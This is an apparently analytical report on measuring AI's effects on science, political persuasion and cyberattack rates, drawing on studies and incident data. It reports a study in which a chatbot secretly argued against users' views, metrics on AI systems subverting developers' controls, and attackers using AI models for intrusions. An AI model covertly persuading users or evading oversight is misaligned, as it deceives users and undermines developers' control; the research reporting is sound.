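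Codreanu and colleagues' explanation is that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. Hall's summary of the report in Scientific American, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, makes a similar contrast. The explanation is also plausible on other grounds. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of reading, planning and writing and 300 hours at the bench. If AI halves the first part, the project takes 350 hours, a saving of 12.5%, but the lab can produce plans twice as fast. Unless it gets more bench time, untested plans will pile up.

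In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who sign up for such a plan are more hopeful than most, but their forecast is worth recording, along with how each field would recognize faster discovery.

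### Counting solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to having a direct measure of discovery, because the literature records when a conjecture is proved or refuted. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked up when mathematicians had resolved each one. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

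The change is far too large to come from the method. Fewer than 32 problems in 34 years is less than half a problem every six months, so the recent rate is about 70 times the old one. If half of the 32 dropped out, it would still be more than 30 times. The exact multiple is less certain because the ranking could favor the present. Open problems collect mentions every year, so a list based on total mentions favors problems that earlier mathematicians failed to solve, which makes their record look worse. News of a solution also brings new mentions. Ranking problems using only papers from before, say, 2015, and then counting how many were solved in each later year would correct for this. Anyone can still do this because papers are dated.

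Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 of the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had moved from open to solved, but some of the proofs were already years old. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but a count of solved problems should date each one to the year of its proof.

The meaning of "solved" makes a bigger difference. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The release therefore solved about 234 problems, or about 335 if special cases count. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which hardly changes either total. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has the same ambiguity,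 since it gives 243 of its 500 problems the status "Open · subcases solved".

ProofAtlas ranks problems by having AI models compare their importance in pairs, so its top 100 may differ from djbinder's. A count on either list also gives the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved in November with the company's internal models, the same weight as any other entry. According to *About FrontierMath*, the research group Epoch AI sorts the unsolved problems in its benchmark into tiers of significance before they are solved, with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians.

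To measure how good AI is, rather than how fast mathematics is advancing, researchers also need the number of failures. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results, each produced with under $2,000 of computing, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release reported how many problems were attempted, and about 6% were fully solved.

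Any such series will be hard to continue. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in September that people are using up a non-renewable supply of good open problems. Anyone can invent a question, such as the value of some remote digit of pi, but few questions teach mathematicians anything. Mathematicians had resolved at least four of djbinder's 100 problems before the recent 32, so at most 64 are still open. At the recent pace, the list would run out within a year, and the yearly count would then fall to zero however good AI had become. Mathematicians could choose new problems each year and record how important they think each one is before anyone attempts them with AI.

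### Papers that never appear

Other sciences have no list of open problems, and much of AI's possible effect on them will not be visible. Lai and colleagues examine the concern that fabricated papers will erode knowledge. Databases already track papers that journals retract after publication, but most rejected papers have no public record, and only editors and reviewers could supply one.

Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 fabricated papers a year and lets 50 through. AI then makes fabrication easier, and 3,000 arrive. If the reviewers work harder and still let only 50 through, the number of retractions will stay the same, and the published record would not reflect the threefold rise in fabricated submissions. A rise in retractions would also be ambiguous, since it could come from more fakes or from better checking of old papers.

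The second baseline that Lai and colleagues call for is public trust. Measuring it would require repeatedly surveying people about how reliable they think scientific articles are. Trust may fall after one famous scandal even if the share of bad papers hasn't changed, and it may hold steady while that share rises.

### What science needs to record now

Five things that publication databases leave out would help separate more science from more papers:

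| Record | What exists already | Can anyone rebuild the past? |
|---|---|---|
| Time from idea to result | Submission dates, and start dates for registered clinical trials | Partly, from grant applications and ethics approvals |
| Replication rates | Separate projects in a few fields | Yes, while methods, data and materials survive |
| Rejected submissions | Publishers' own files, and public records at some conferences | Only if the publishers kept the files |
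| Reviewers' hours | Very little | No |
| Negative results | Trial registries and laboratory notebooks | Rarely |

Replication rates are the baseline that can most easily be measured later. In 2028 a team could draw 200 papers from 2021 and 200 from 2027 at random, repeat the studies, and compare how often the results hold up. The team should choose the 2021 papers soon and ask their authors for data and materials, because researchers retire and laboratories throw things out.

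Journals need to start recording reviewers' hours now, which would take almost no effort. A journal could add one question to its review form asking how long the review took and another asking whether the reviewer used AI. Publishers could also agree to keep rejected manuscripts and release yearly totals by field and reason for rejection. They would need to track papers from journal to journal so that the totals count a bad paper once even if four journals reject it.

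Negative results matter more as testing gets easier. At the usual 5% threshold, a lab that tests 100 false ideas will find about five that appear to work, and a lab that uses AI to test 1,000 will find about 50. If both publish only those results, the second lab will produce ten times as many papers, all of them wrong. Readers could recognize this if labs also reported how many ideas they had tested. When AI runs the analysis, software can log this number automatically if the lab sets up the log beforehand.

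### AI research as a case

The same gaps matter most in research on AI itself, where faster progress could speed up further progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed metrics in March in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They think existing data consist mainly of benchmark scores, which concentrate on programming and don't show how much AI speeds up real research or what the consequences are.

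Some of Chan and colleagues' metrics track how far automation has gone, such as how many researchers there are, how they divide their time, and how much of a company's research budget goes on computing and equipment instead of people. Others track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as research on making systems more capable. The rest concern oversight, such as how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, how often those systems subvert their developers' controls, and how many defects in AI-made work reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues are interested in the gap between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets, which could widen if AI produces experiments and code faster than people can check them.

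No single measure would be enough. For example, the share of a company's budget spent on computing also rises when it trains a larger model with the same staff. But it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

Companies disclose much less than this. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's statement that AI generates 50% of new code at Google, but that share is consistent with very different situations. If engineers used to write 100 lines a day and now write 50 while AI writes the other 50, AI has replaced half of their coding. If they still write 100 and AI adds another 100, the amount of code to check has doubled. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much code was written before, which a company can recover from its archives, and the engineers' hours, which it usually can't. METR's outside assessment of Anthropic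 went further, despite heavy redactions.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive figures confidentially with governments, which could publish totals for the industry. Outsiders could estimate headcounts and computing use from public sources, and build software for tracking researchers' time. The time records are the most urgent, because budgets, headcounts and computing logs will still be available in 2028 if companies keep them. METR's formula for how much AI speeds up research uses the share of the day that people spent coding before AI, and at companies where AI already writes half the code, people can now only estimate that share from memory.

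## Conversation logs and exposure to persuasion by AI

Memory is an even poorer guide to persuasion, because people often don't notice what changed their mind. Experiments show that a single conversation with a chatbot can change people's opinions substantially. Researchers know much less about how many people encounter AI-made attempts to change their views, how often, and on what subjects.

The effect on a population depends on both. It is roughly the product of three numbers:

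$$\text{average shift} = e \times c \times s$$

Here $e$ is how far one contact moves a person, $c$ is the average number of contacts per person, and $s$ is the share of the effect that remains at the time of measurement. Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, one person in 20 has such a conversation, and half the effect wears off before election day. The average shift is then 10 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.25 points. If one person in two had the conversation, the average shift would be 2.5 points, but the experiment that measured the 10-point effect would have had the same result.

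### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A program then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Participants rated the proposal again after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

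| Persuader | Shift compared with a nonpolitical chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

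Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so $s$ was about one seventh. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

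### Eight weeks of covert argument

Those participants were in a paid study and had agreed to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

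Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert campaign moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation by 21, when support for a payment of $1,500 a month is treated as a vote. The first estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more precise index of three questions, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

If an openly persuasive chatbot had one conversation each with 5% of a population, the average would move by 21 × 0.05, or about 1 point. That is as much as the covert campaign achieved by running in everybody's assistant for eight weeks. Measured by the three-question index, the open chatbot would have to reach about 9% of people to match the campaign. By either measure, the size of the shift depends mainly on how many people would sit through such a conversation. This calculation leaves out decay. If only a seventh of the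 effect lasted ten months, the 1-point shift would shrink to 0.15.

The covert campaign did badly partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen an argument about it. The researchers then put an economic news story in the users' daily digest and suggested economic questions on the home page, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign. Adjusting for people who never saw an argument only doubles the effect, to 0.068 standard deviations.

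More contacts didn't increase persuasion either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the top third's opinions moved no further. Multiplying by $c$ may therefore overstate the effect of repeated brief mentions. Nobody has yet shown whether repeated long conversations have a cumulative effect.

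Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of chatbots to democracies. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. But the researchers gave the model mild instructions and didn't train it to persuade, and other research has found that such training makes models more persuasive.

They also expect the people who raise politics with a chatbot to be the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. This is plausible for a presidential race but less so for a local one. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) said they rely on chatbots for races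 with little news coverage. If 10% of voters asked about a judge they had never heard of, and the answers moved a fifth of them the same way, the result would shift by 2 points, which an average over all races would hide.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. This is a good argument against very large effects so far, but a weak one against effects of a percentage point or two, which ordinary polls can't distinguish from noise and nobody can trace to AI without records of who was exposed.

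### The baseline from human campaigns

Political scientists have measured the effects of human campaigns for decades, which gives a baseline for $e$. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns that contacted voters early often seemed to persuade them, but the effect faded before election day.

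In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 experiments on political advertisements, which moved a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The covert chatbot also moved opinion by 0.05 points, on a separate five-point scale, and the open conversation moved it by 0.49. The comparison overstates the chatbot's persuasiveness relative to the advertisements, because many Americans have never thought much about basic income but already have an opinion of a presidential candidate.

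AI may replace other persuasion instead of adding to it, so estimating its effect requires a baseline of how much persuasion people encountered beforehand. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up sample, an AI conversation that replaced one with a human persuader would have moved opinion by an extra 5.6 points at first and 1.5 points some months later. An AI conversation that replaced nothing would have added 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points later.

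For online advertising, the main record is the public archives of political ads that Meta and Google opened in 2018, which show who paid for each ad and roughly how many times people saw it. Both companies stopped accepting political ads in the European Union in fall 2025, as new transparency rules came into force, which ended the European series. The Irish writer Liz Carolan reported at the time that Google's archive of earlier European ads had also disappeared, so researchers who had not downloaded the data may have lost their baseline.

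### How companies sort conversations

Chatbot companies hold the most complete record of $c$, because their servers store the conversations. Several have published studies of what people use chatbots for. Google has studied its Gemini chatbot, but according to Bick and colleagues its task-level data are not public. In the three studies below, an AI model reads a sample of conversations and sorts them into categories, so that staff don't have to read private messages.

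| Company and product | Earliest conversations sorted | Main categories | Some of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing Copilot | January 2024 | Work activities, how much of each the AI can do, and how well | Microsoft's other AI products |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | May 2024 | Topic, work or private use, and whether users want an answer or a finished product | Business accounts |
| Anthropic, Claude (the Economic Index) | December 2024 | Work tasks, and whether people hand over the task or work on it with Claude | At first, business customers |

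All three begin more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so none covers the first users. The best public substitute is WildChat, a collection of conversations that researchers began in April 2023 by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share what they typed. Those people aren't typical, but anyone can still reclassify their conversations.

Bick and colleagues, whose survey asks workers which tasks they use AI for, criticize the companies' studies for assigning conversations to occupational tasks without knowing the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. A lawyer editing a contract and a nurse editing a report both fall into this category. The ten largest categories account for 46–61% of use in the companies' data but 22% in the survey.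 The correlation between any two of the four sources is below 0.4. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting conversations by basic activities, such as writing, instead of by occupational tasks.

Political conversations have the same problem. A question about a candidate's tax plan could come from an undecided voter, a student, a journalist or the candidate's own staff. Only the undecided voter is a likely target for persuasion, and it's often impossible to tell from the text who is asking.

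Changes to the product can also cause a trend in the logs. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the share of Claude conversations in which people worked with the AI had risen by 5 percentage points to 52%, while the share in which they handed over the task had fallen to 45%. In its previous report, handing over the task had been more common. Between the two reports, Claude had gained features including file creation and a lasting memory.

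### From conversations to people

Anthropic has published the most detail on politics, but the figures use several definitions:

| Period in 2026 | What counts | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| September 21–27 | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| September 21–27 | Specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
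| September 21–27 | Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touches on politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
| Election Day | Specifically about elections or voting | Over 5% |

The first row comes from Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, a newsletter's analysis of the Economic Index, and the September rows come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Most of the elevenfold difference between the first two rows must come from the broader definition rather than from growth in political use over the summer. The rise in election conversations from 0.51% to over 5% is more trustworthy because the definition stayed the same. The 0.01% is about 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000, too few to show much about who asks.

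None of these figures shows how many people had such conversations. Suppose the average user has 20 conversations a week, and 0.51% of all conversations are about elections. If the subject comes up at random, about 10% of users discuss elections in a given week. If each user who discusses elections has five such conversations that week, only about 2% do. The same share of conversations is therefore consistent with a fivefold difference in how many people a persuasive chatbot could reach.

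Anthropic could count, per account, how often a user encounters political arguments. Its system for studying conversations, Anthropic Insights, has Claude answer a fixed list of questions about each conversation in a sample, then reports totals and omits any group that is too small. Since February 2026, three outside teams, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, have been able to submit their own questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that each study draws a new random sample and none follows users over time. This protects privacy, but it also prevents researchers from measuring the same person's repeated exposure to political arguments.

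Another problem described in the appendix is that Claude will find whatever a question presupposes. If researchers asked Claude which political view it promoted in each conversation, it would name one even when the user had asked for a recipe, so they would have to allow the answer "none". Anthropic also withheld groups covering about 3–4% of the conversations in each study, mostly because they described how users had got around its safeguards.

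The biggest omission is use of AI models outside consumer apps. The figures on political use cover only Claude's consumer app, and the outside teams' samples exclude models that people connect to their own software. Campaigns and covert influence operations would normally use models that way, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that both already use AI to exchange messages with voters. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has a log.

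Free Systems used the Economic Index to measure how primary elections affect political use of AI. Eight states with primaries in May had enough political conversations to appear in the data for both April and May. The political share of conversations in those states rose from about 0.4% to 0.5%, while it hardly changed in 22 states with later primaries. Free Systems estimates that the primaries increased the share by about 20%. But Google searches for "primary election" were already rising in the eight states in April, so April was too late for a baseline and the estimate is probably too low. Data from February would have helped.

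### Asking people instead

Surveys can estimate how many people use chatbots, including those who use several. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites survey findings that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 British election. It also cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally, and 39% said they had used it to understand politics at least rarely. NPR cites a Pew finding that about half of American adults use chatbots and 42% of those users search for information with them, or about a fifth of all adults.

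The 39% is compatible with the tiny shares in Anthropic's data because it is a share of people, while Anthropic's figures are shares of conversations. Someone who has asked one political question in 500 conversations belongs to the 39%, but only 0.2% of their conversations are political. For the sum, surveys should ask how many political conversations people had in the past week, how long they lasted, and whether the person or the chatbot raised the subject. People will often miss covert persuasion, so their answers about who raised the subject will be the least reliable.

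The British 13% is a usable baseline because researchers can ask voters the same question in the week before the next general election. It also predates the appearance of AI answers in search results in many countries. People now read those answers without deciding to use a chatbot, so a question about chatbots will miss this exposure.

### Recording what the models say

Exposure also depends on what the AI's answers contain. Metaxa and Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2026, propose asking many models the same political questions every day or week and saving the answers. Nobody can do this afterwards for a commercial chatbot, because its maker changes the model, its hidden instructions and its safety filters, often without announcing it. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since anyone with a saved copy can ask it the same questions years later, though without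 the search tools and filters originally used with it.

Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, asks AI models about hundreds of contested subjects every week. In August 2025 it found signs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had begun to refuse more questions about Israel. A month later, as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to its earlier rate within a week. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data can't prove the cause, but nobody could have detected these changes without data from earlier weeks.

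Chatbots give varying answers to the same question, so Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each one 15 to 25 times. If a model refuses a question 30% of the time, asking 20 times measures that rate only to within about 20 percentage points. Asking 50 related questions 20 times each narrows the margin to about 3 points. Asking ten chatbots 300 questions each, 20 times a week, would produce about 3.1 million answers a year. At one cent per answer, that would cost about $31,000 for one language without personalization. Each additional language or type of user would add the same amount.

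A record of answers to political questions would still miss the kind of campaign that Velez and colleagues tested, because their assistant slipped its arguments into conversations about jobs and money. The monitors would also need to record answers to everyday questions. If a chatbot normally mentions basic income in 1% of replies to everyday questions about money, and a secret instruction raises this to 3.4%, the mentions in 1,000 replies would rise from about 10 to about 34. That increase is easy to see if somebody asked the same 1,000 questions beforehand.

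Many chatbots now remember their users, so a researcher testing one from a new account may get different answers than a longtime user would. Metaxa and Engler want companies to make such research cheaper and lawmakers to protect researchers from lawsuits.

### Donated conversations

Users can supply the conversation logs that companies don't publish. ChatGPT lets people download their saved conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Researchers can recruit a panel, ask the members to donate these files, and survey their opinions at the same time, which would link each person's exposure to their opinions. The files can also cover past years, because someone who has used ChatGPT since 2022 and never deleted anything may still have the whole record. Conversations that people had without signing in are gone, as are most AI answers on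 search pages.

Donors differ from other users. If 10% of users discuss politics with a chatbot, and they are half as likely as the rest to hand over their files, only about 5% of donors will discuss politics with one. Researchers can reduce this reluctance by giving donors a program that counts political conversations on their own computer and sends only the totals. The totals would be enough to estimate $c$, but researchers could not reclassify the conversations later using better categories.

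Full transcripts carry other risks. Hackenburg and colleagues published their measurements but not most of their transcripts, because UK AI Security Institute policy forbids it. The transcripts often contain personal details, and transcripts labelled with how much each conversation changed someone's views could help train more persuasive models. Aggregated data seem much safer. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the grouped data it planned to publish, and they could not identify any.

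A donation panel could also continue if a company stopped publishing usage data. Goldschlag warns that a company can stop publishing statistics whenever they no longer benefit it, and social media researchers lost a data source this way when Meta closed CrowdTangle. According to a reader discussion at Free Systems, OpenAI and Google share usage data but with less detail on politics than Anthropic, so a decision by one company could end the most detailed public series. Researchers can keep copies of what Anthropic has already released, but they can't continue the series without the company. To build a record that no single company could end, researchers could recruit a few thousand users of different chatbots before the 2028 US presidential campaign and ask them to donate their files every few months.

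## Incident reports and the rate of cyberattacks

A criminal who runs an open-weight AI model on a private computer leaves no logs with any AI company, so most evidence about cyberattacks has to come from the victims. Victims often don't know that someone has broken in, and many who do know tell nobody.

### From attempts to reports

The number of reported incidents, $R$, is the product of four things:

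$$R = A \times s \times d \times r$$

$A$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed, $d$ the share of successful attacks that victims detect, and $r$ the share of detected attacks that they report. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year against a country's hospitals. If 2% succeed, and the hospitals detect half of those and report 40% of what they detect, the authorities receive 40 reports.

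If reports rise from 40 to 80 the next year, attempts may have doubled, or the success rate may have risen from 2% to 4%. In either case, the hospitals suffered 400 successful attacks instead of 200. Alternatively, the hospitals may have detected every successful attack instead of half, or reported 80% of the attacks they detected instead of 40%. Then the number of successful attacks stayed at 200.

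AI can raise or lower each of the first three factors. It makes attacks easier to attempt. It helps attackers find ways in and helps defenders close them first. It helps security teams spot intruders, and may help intruders hide. These effects can cancel out. If attempts triple while better patching cuts the success rate to a third of its earlier level, the incident count stays the same.

Reporting laws mostly change the share of attacks that victims report, which can be very low. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a gang that used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI could see whom Hive had attacked, and found that only about 20% of the victims had reported it to law enforcement. A law that raised this share to 40% would double the number of reported attacks even if the number of actual attacks stayed the same.

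Counts of reported incidents can also change for administrative reasons. According to The HIPAA Journal's *October 2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report*, the US health department's Office for Civil Rights added no breaches to its public list that month because of the government shutdown. The lack of new entries is therefore not evidence that attacks on American health care stopped.

### Japan's October

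Companies in Japan must report serious breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering them. On October 28, 2026 the commission released *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a short note that counts the reports of unauthorized access by month:

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Number of people affected still unknown |
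|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 57 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 197 |

The commission received 5.6 reports a day from April to June. The rate had nearly doubled by September, and in October it was about nine times the spring rate. *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com staff analysis, gives 1,256 reports for fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026. The commission received 1,264 in the next six months, from April to September.

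The commission had never released preliminary figures like these, so outsiders can't compare October 2026 with earlier Octobers. This baseline is probably easy to rebuild. Reporting became compulsory in April 2022, and if the commission kept the files, it could publish monthly counts from then on. That would give researchers eight months of data from before ChatGPT's release and more than four years from before the surge.

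Several things besides new attacks could have raised the October figure. First, one attack can produce many reports. The commission warns in its note that if somebody breaks into a supplier that stores a company's customer data, both the supplier and the company may report the same event. On October 7, a ransomware attack on IDCF Cloud, a Japanese hosting service, affected 495 companies and local governments, according to INTERNET Watch's *「IDCFクラウド」障害の原因はランサムウェア攻撃* (2026).

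Nobody has published how many of those 495 filed a report. If all of them did, the other 335 reports would come to 21 a day, or 3.7 times the spring rate instead of nine times. Fewer than 495 must be in the commission's count, because it leaves out government bodies. The hosting company also announced on October 27 that no data had leaked (INTERNET Watch, *「IDCFクラウド」が不正アクセスの調査結果公開*, 2026). But 梅林 (2026) notes in the ITmedia article *不正アクセスによる漏えい人数、半年余りでのべ2億6000万人に* that the count includes suspected leaks, so some clients may have reported before the announcement. This one attack could account for anything from almost none of the October reports to more than half.

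Shared suppliers have distorted Japanese figures before. The Japan Times (2025) reported that personal data breaches rose 57% in fiscal 2024 to a record 19,056, and that the Personal Information Protection Commission linked the increase to an attack on MK System, which runs software for personnel departments. The commission attributes 2,745 reports to that attack. If all of these are among the 19,056, the rise without them would have been about 34%. A shared system can also make reports appear to drop the following year. JIPDEC, which certifies Japanese firms' handling of personal data, publishes a yearly summary, and its *2024年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2025) shows that reports of unauthorized access fell by about half, from 670 to 346, only because several firms had been hit through one system the year before. By December 2026, Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in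 Japan* (2026) was reporting a sharp increase in breaches through suppliers.

Companies may also have looked harder for break-ins after October 9, when the government warned firms that hold personal data to check their web systems and suppliers. If a firm then found a break-in from August, its report would appear in the October count, because the commission sorts reports by the date it receives them.

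The commission could test this by using its reports of breaches other than break-ins as a comparison group. It received 17,139 breach reports from private organizations in fiscal 2025, according to *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, and most had nothing to do with break-ins. In JIPDEC's data, about 71% of leaks came from documents delivered to the wrong person or messages sent to the wrong address, which attackers with AI don't cause. If reports of misdirected mail also jumped in October, companies had become more willing to report, but if they stayed flat, the rise in break-ins is probably real.

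Other Japanese counts are less dramatic, though they cover earlier months. Police received 123 reports of ransomware in the first half of 2026, the most for any half-year since the count began in 2020 but only slightly more than the 116 of a year before (春夏冬, 2026, *サイバー攻撃と情報漏えいの全体像*). Trend Micro's *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025) found 559 publicly announced incidents in 2025, less than half of what the commission received in fiscal 2025. Trend Micro has also started to count organizations hit through someone else's breach, so its newer figures don't match its older quarterly ones.

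### How officials decided that AI was involved

ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) summarizes an October 26 document from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office about the attacks. According to the document, the attackers searched the country's public web systems exhaustively, broke in wherever they found an opening, and took personal data within a fairly short time. The office considers it highly likely that they used AI to survey targets and break in. The summary doesn't explain how the office reached this judgment, and "Double Trouble" reports only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026), in The Straits Times, attributes the wave in both countries to AI. *Cyberattacks Are Skyrocketing in Japan* (Gooding, 2026) reports that researchers have traced some intrusions to attackers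 using AI, but a few traced cases are not enough to determine AI's share of the 830.

Scanning many targets quickly is weak evidence of AI, because attackers could automate it long before chat assistants. ZMap, a free program from 2013, can check every public IPv4 address for a given open port in under 45 minutes. Breaking in and finding valuable data are harder to automate, so the speed of those steps is better evidence.

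Investigators could test their criteria for identifying AI-assisted break-ins by applying them to old cases, as researchers tested AI-text detectors on old web pages. Suppose the criteria mark 60% of the October 2026 break-ins as AI-assisted, but also 40% of the break-ins from 2021, when attackers had no such tools. If the criteria catch every real case, the true share in 2026 is (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 33%.

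AI companies sometimes have better evidence in their own logs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which leave no such logs, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. In the formula, this is a rise in $A$, while $s$ still depends largely on the defenders. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least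 October, Newsweek reported.

The timing of both warnings fits Japan's figures. But a warning also prompts organizations to check their systems and report what they find, so this winter's counts will partly measure the effect of the warnings.

### The longer series

Six longer-running sources are often used to judge trends in cybercrime. The British government runs the Cyber Security Breaches Survey, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints. Verizon publishes a yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, and Coalition, an American insurer, reports on its customers' claims. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each known software flaw a number, and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimates how quickly attackers exploit new flaws.

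| Series | Start | Who supplies the data | A recent figure | Attackers' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security Breaches Survey | 2016 | Random sample of organizations | 43% of businesses had a breach or attack (2025 edition) | Victims rarely know |
| FBI complaints | 2000 | Victims who file online | 859,532 complaints, $16.6 billion lost (2024) | Depends on what victims mention |
| Verizon report | 2008 | Investigators, police and other contributors | 12,195 confirmed breaches (2025 edition) | One contributor's estimate for emails |
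| Coalition claims | 2020 | Its policyholders | 1.48 claims per 100 policies (2024) | Not in the published rate |
| CVE list | 1999 | Researchers and software makers | About 48,000 flaws (2025) | No |
| Mandiant time to exploit | 2018 | Cases Mandiant can date | 5 days (2023) | No |

The British survey is the only one that draws a random sample, so it doesn't depend on whether victims go to the authorities. It mostly counts phishing, messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, and many of those attempts fail. The share of businesses that reported a breach or attack was 39% in 2022, 32% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The 18-point rise in 2024 could come from more attacks, more awareness or changes in the survey's questions. An effect of AI would have to be large to stand out from swings like these.

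Verizon's total rose 15% between its 2024 and 2025 editions, from 10,626 breaches to 12,195. The total depends on which organizations contributed cases and how many, so breaches themselves may not have risen 15%. The shares within the total are more useful. For example, the share of breaches that involved a third party, such as a supplier, doubled from 15% to 30%, which fits the Japanese experience. The 2025 edition also included one partner's estimate that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled in two years, but detectors of such text make the same errors as those researchers use on web pages.

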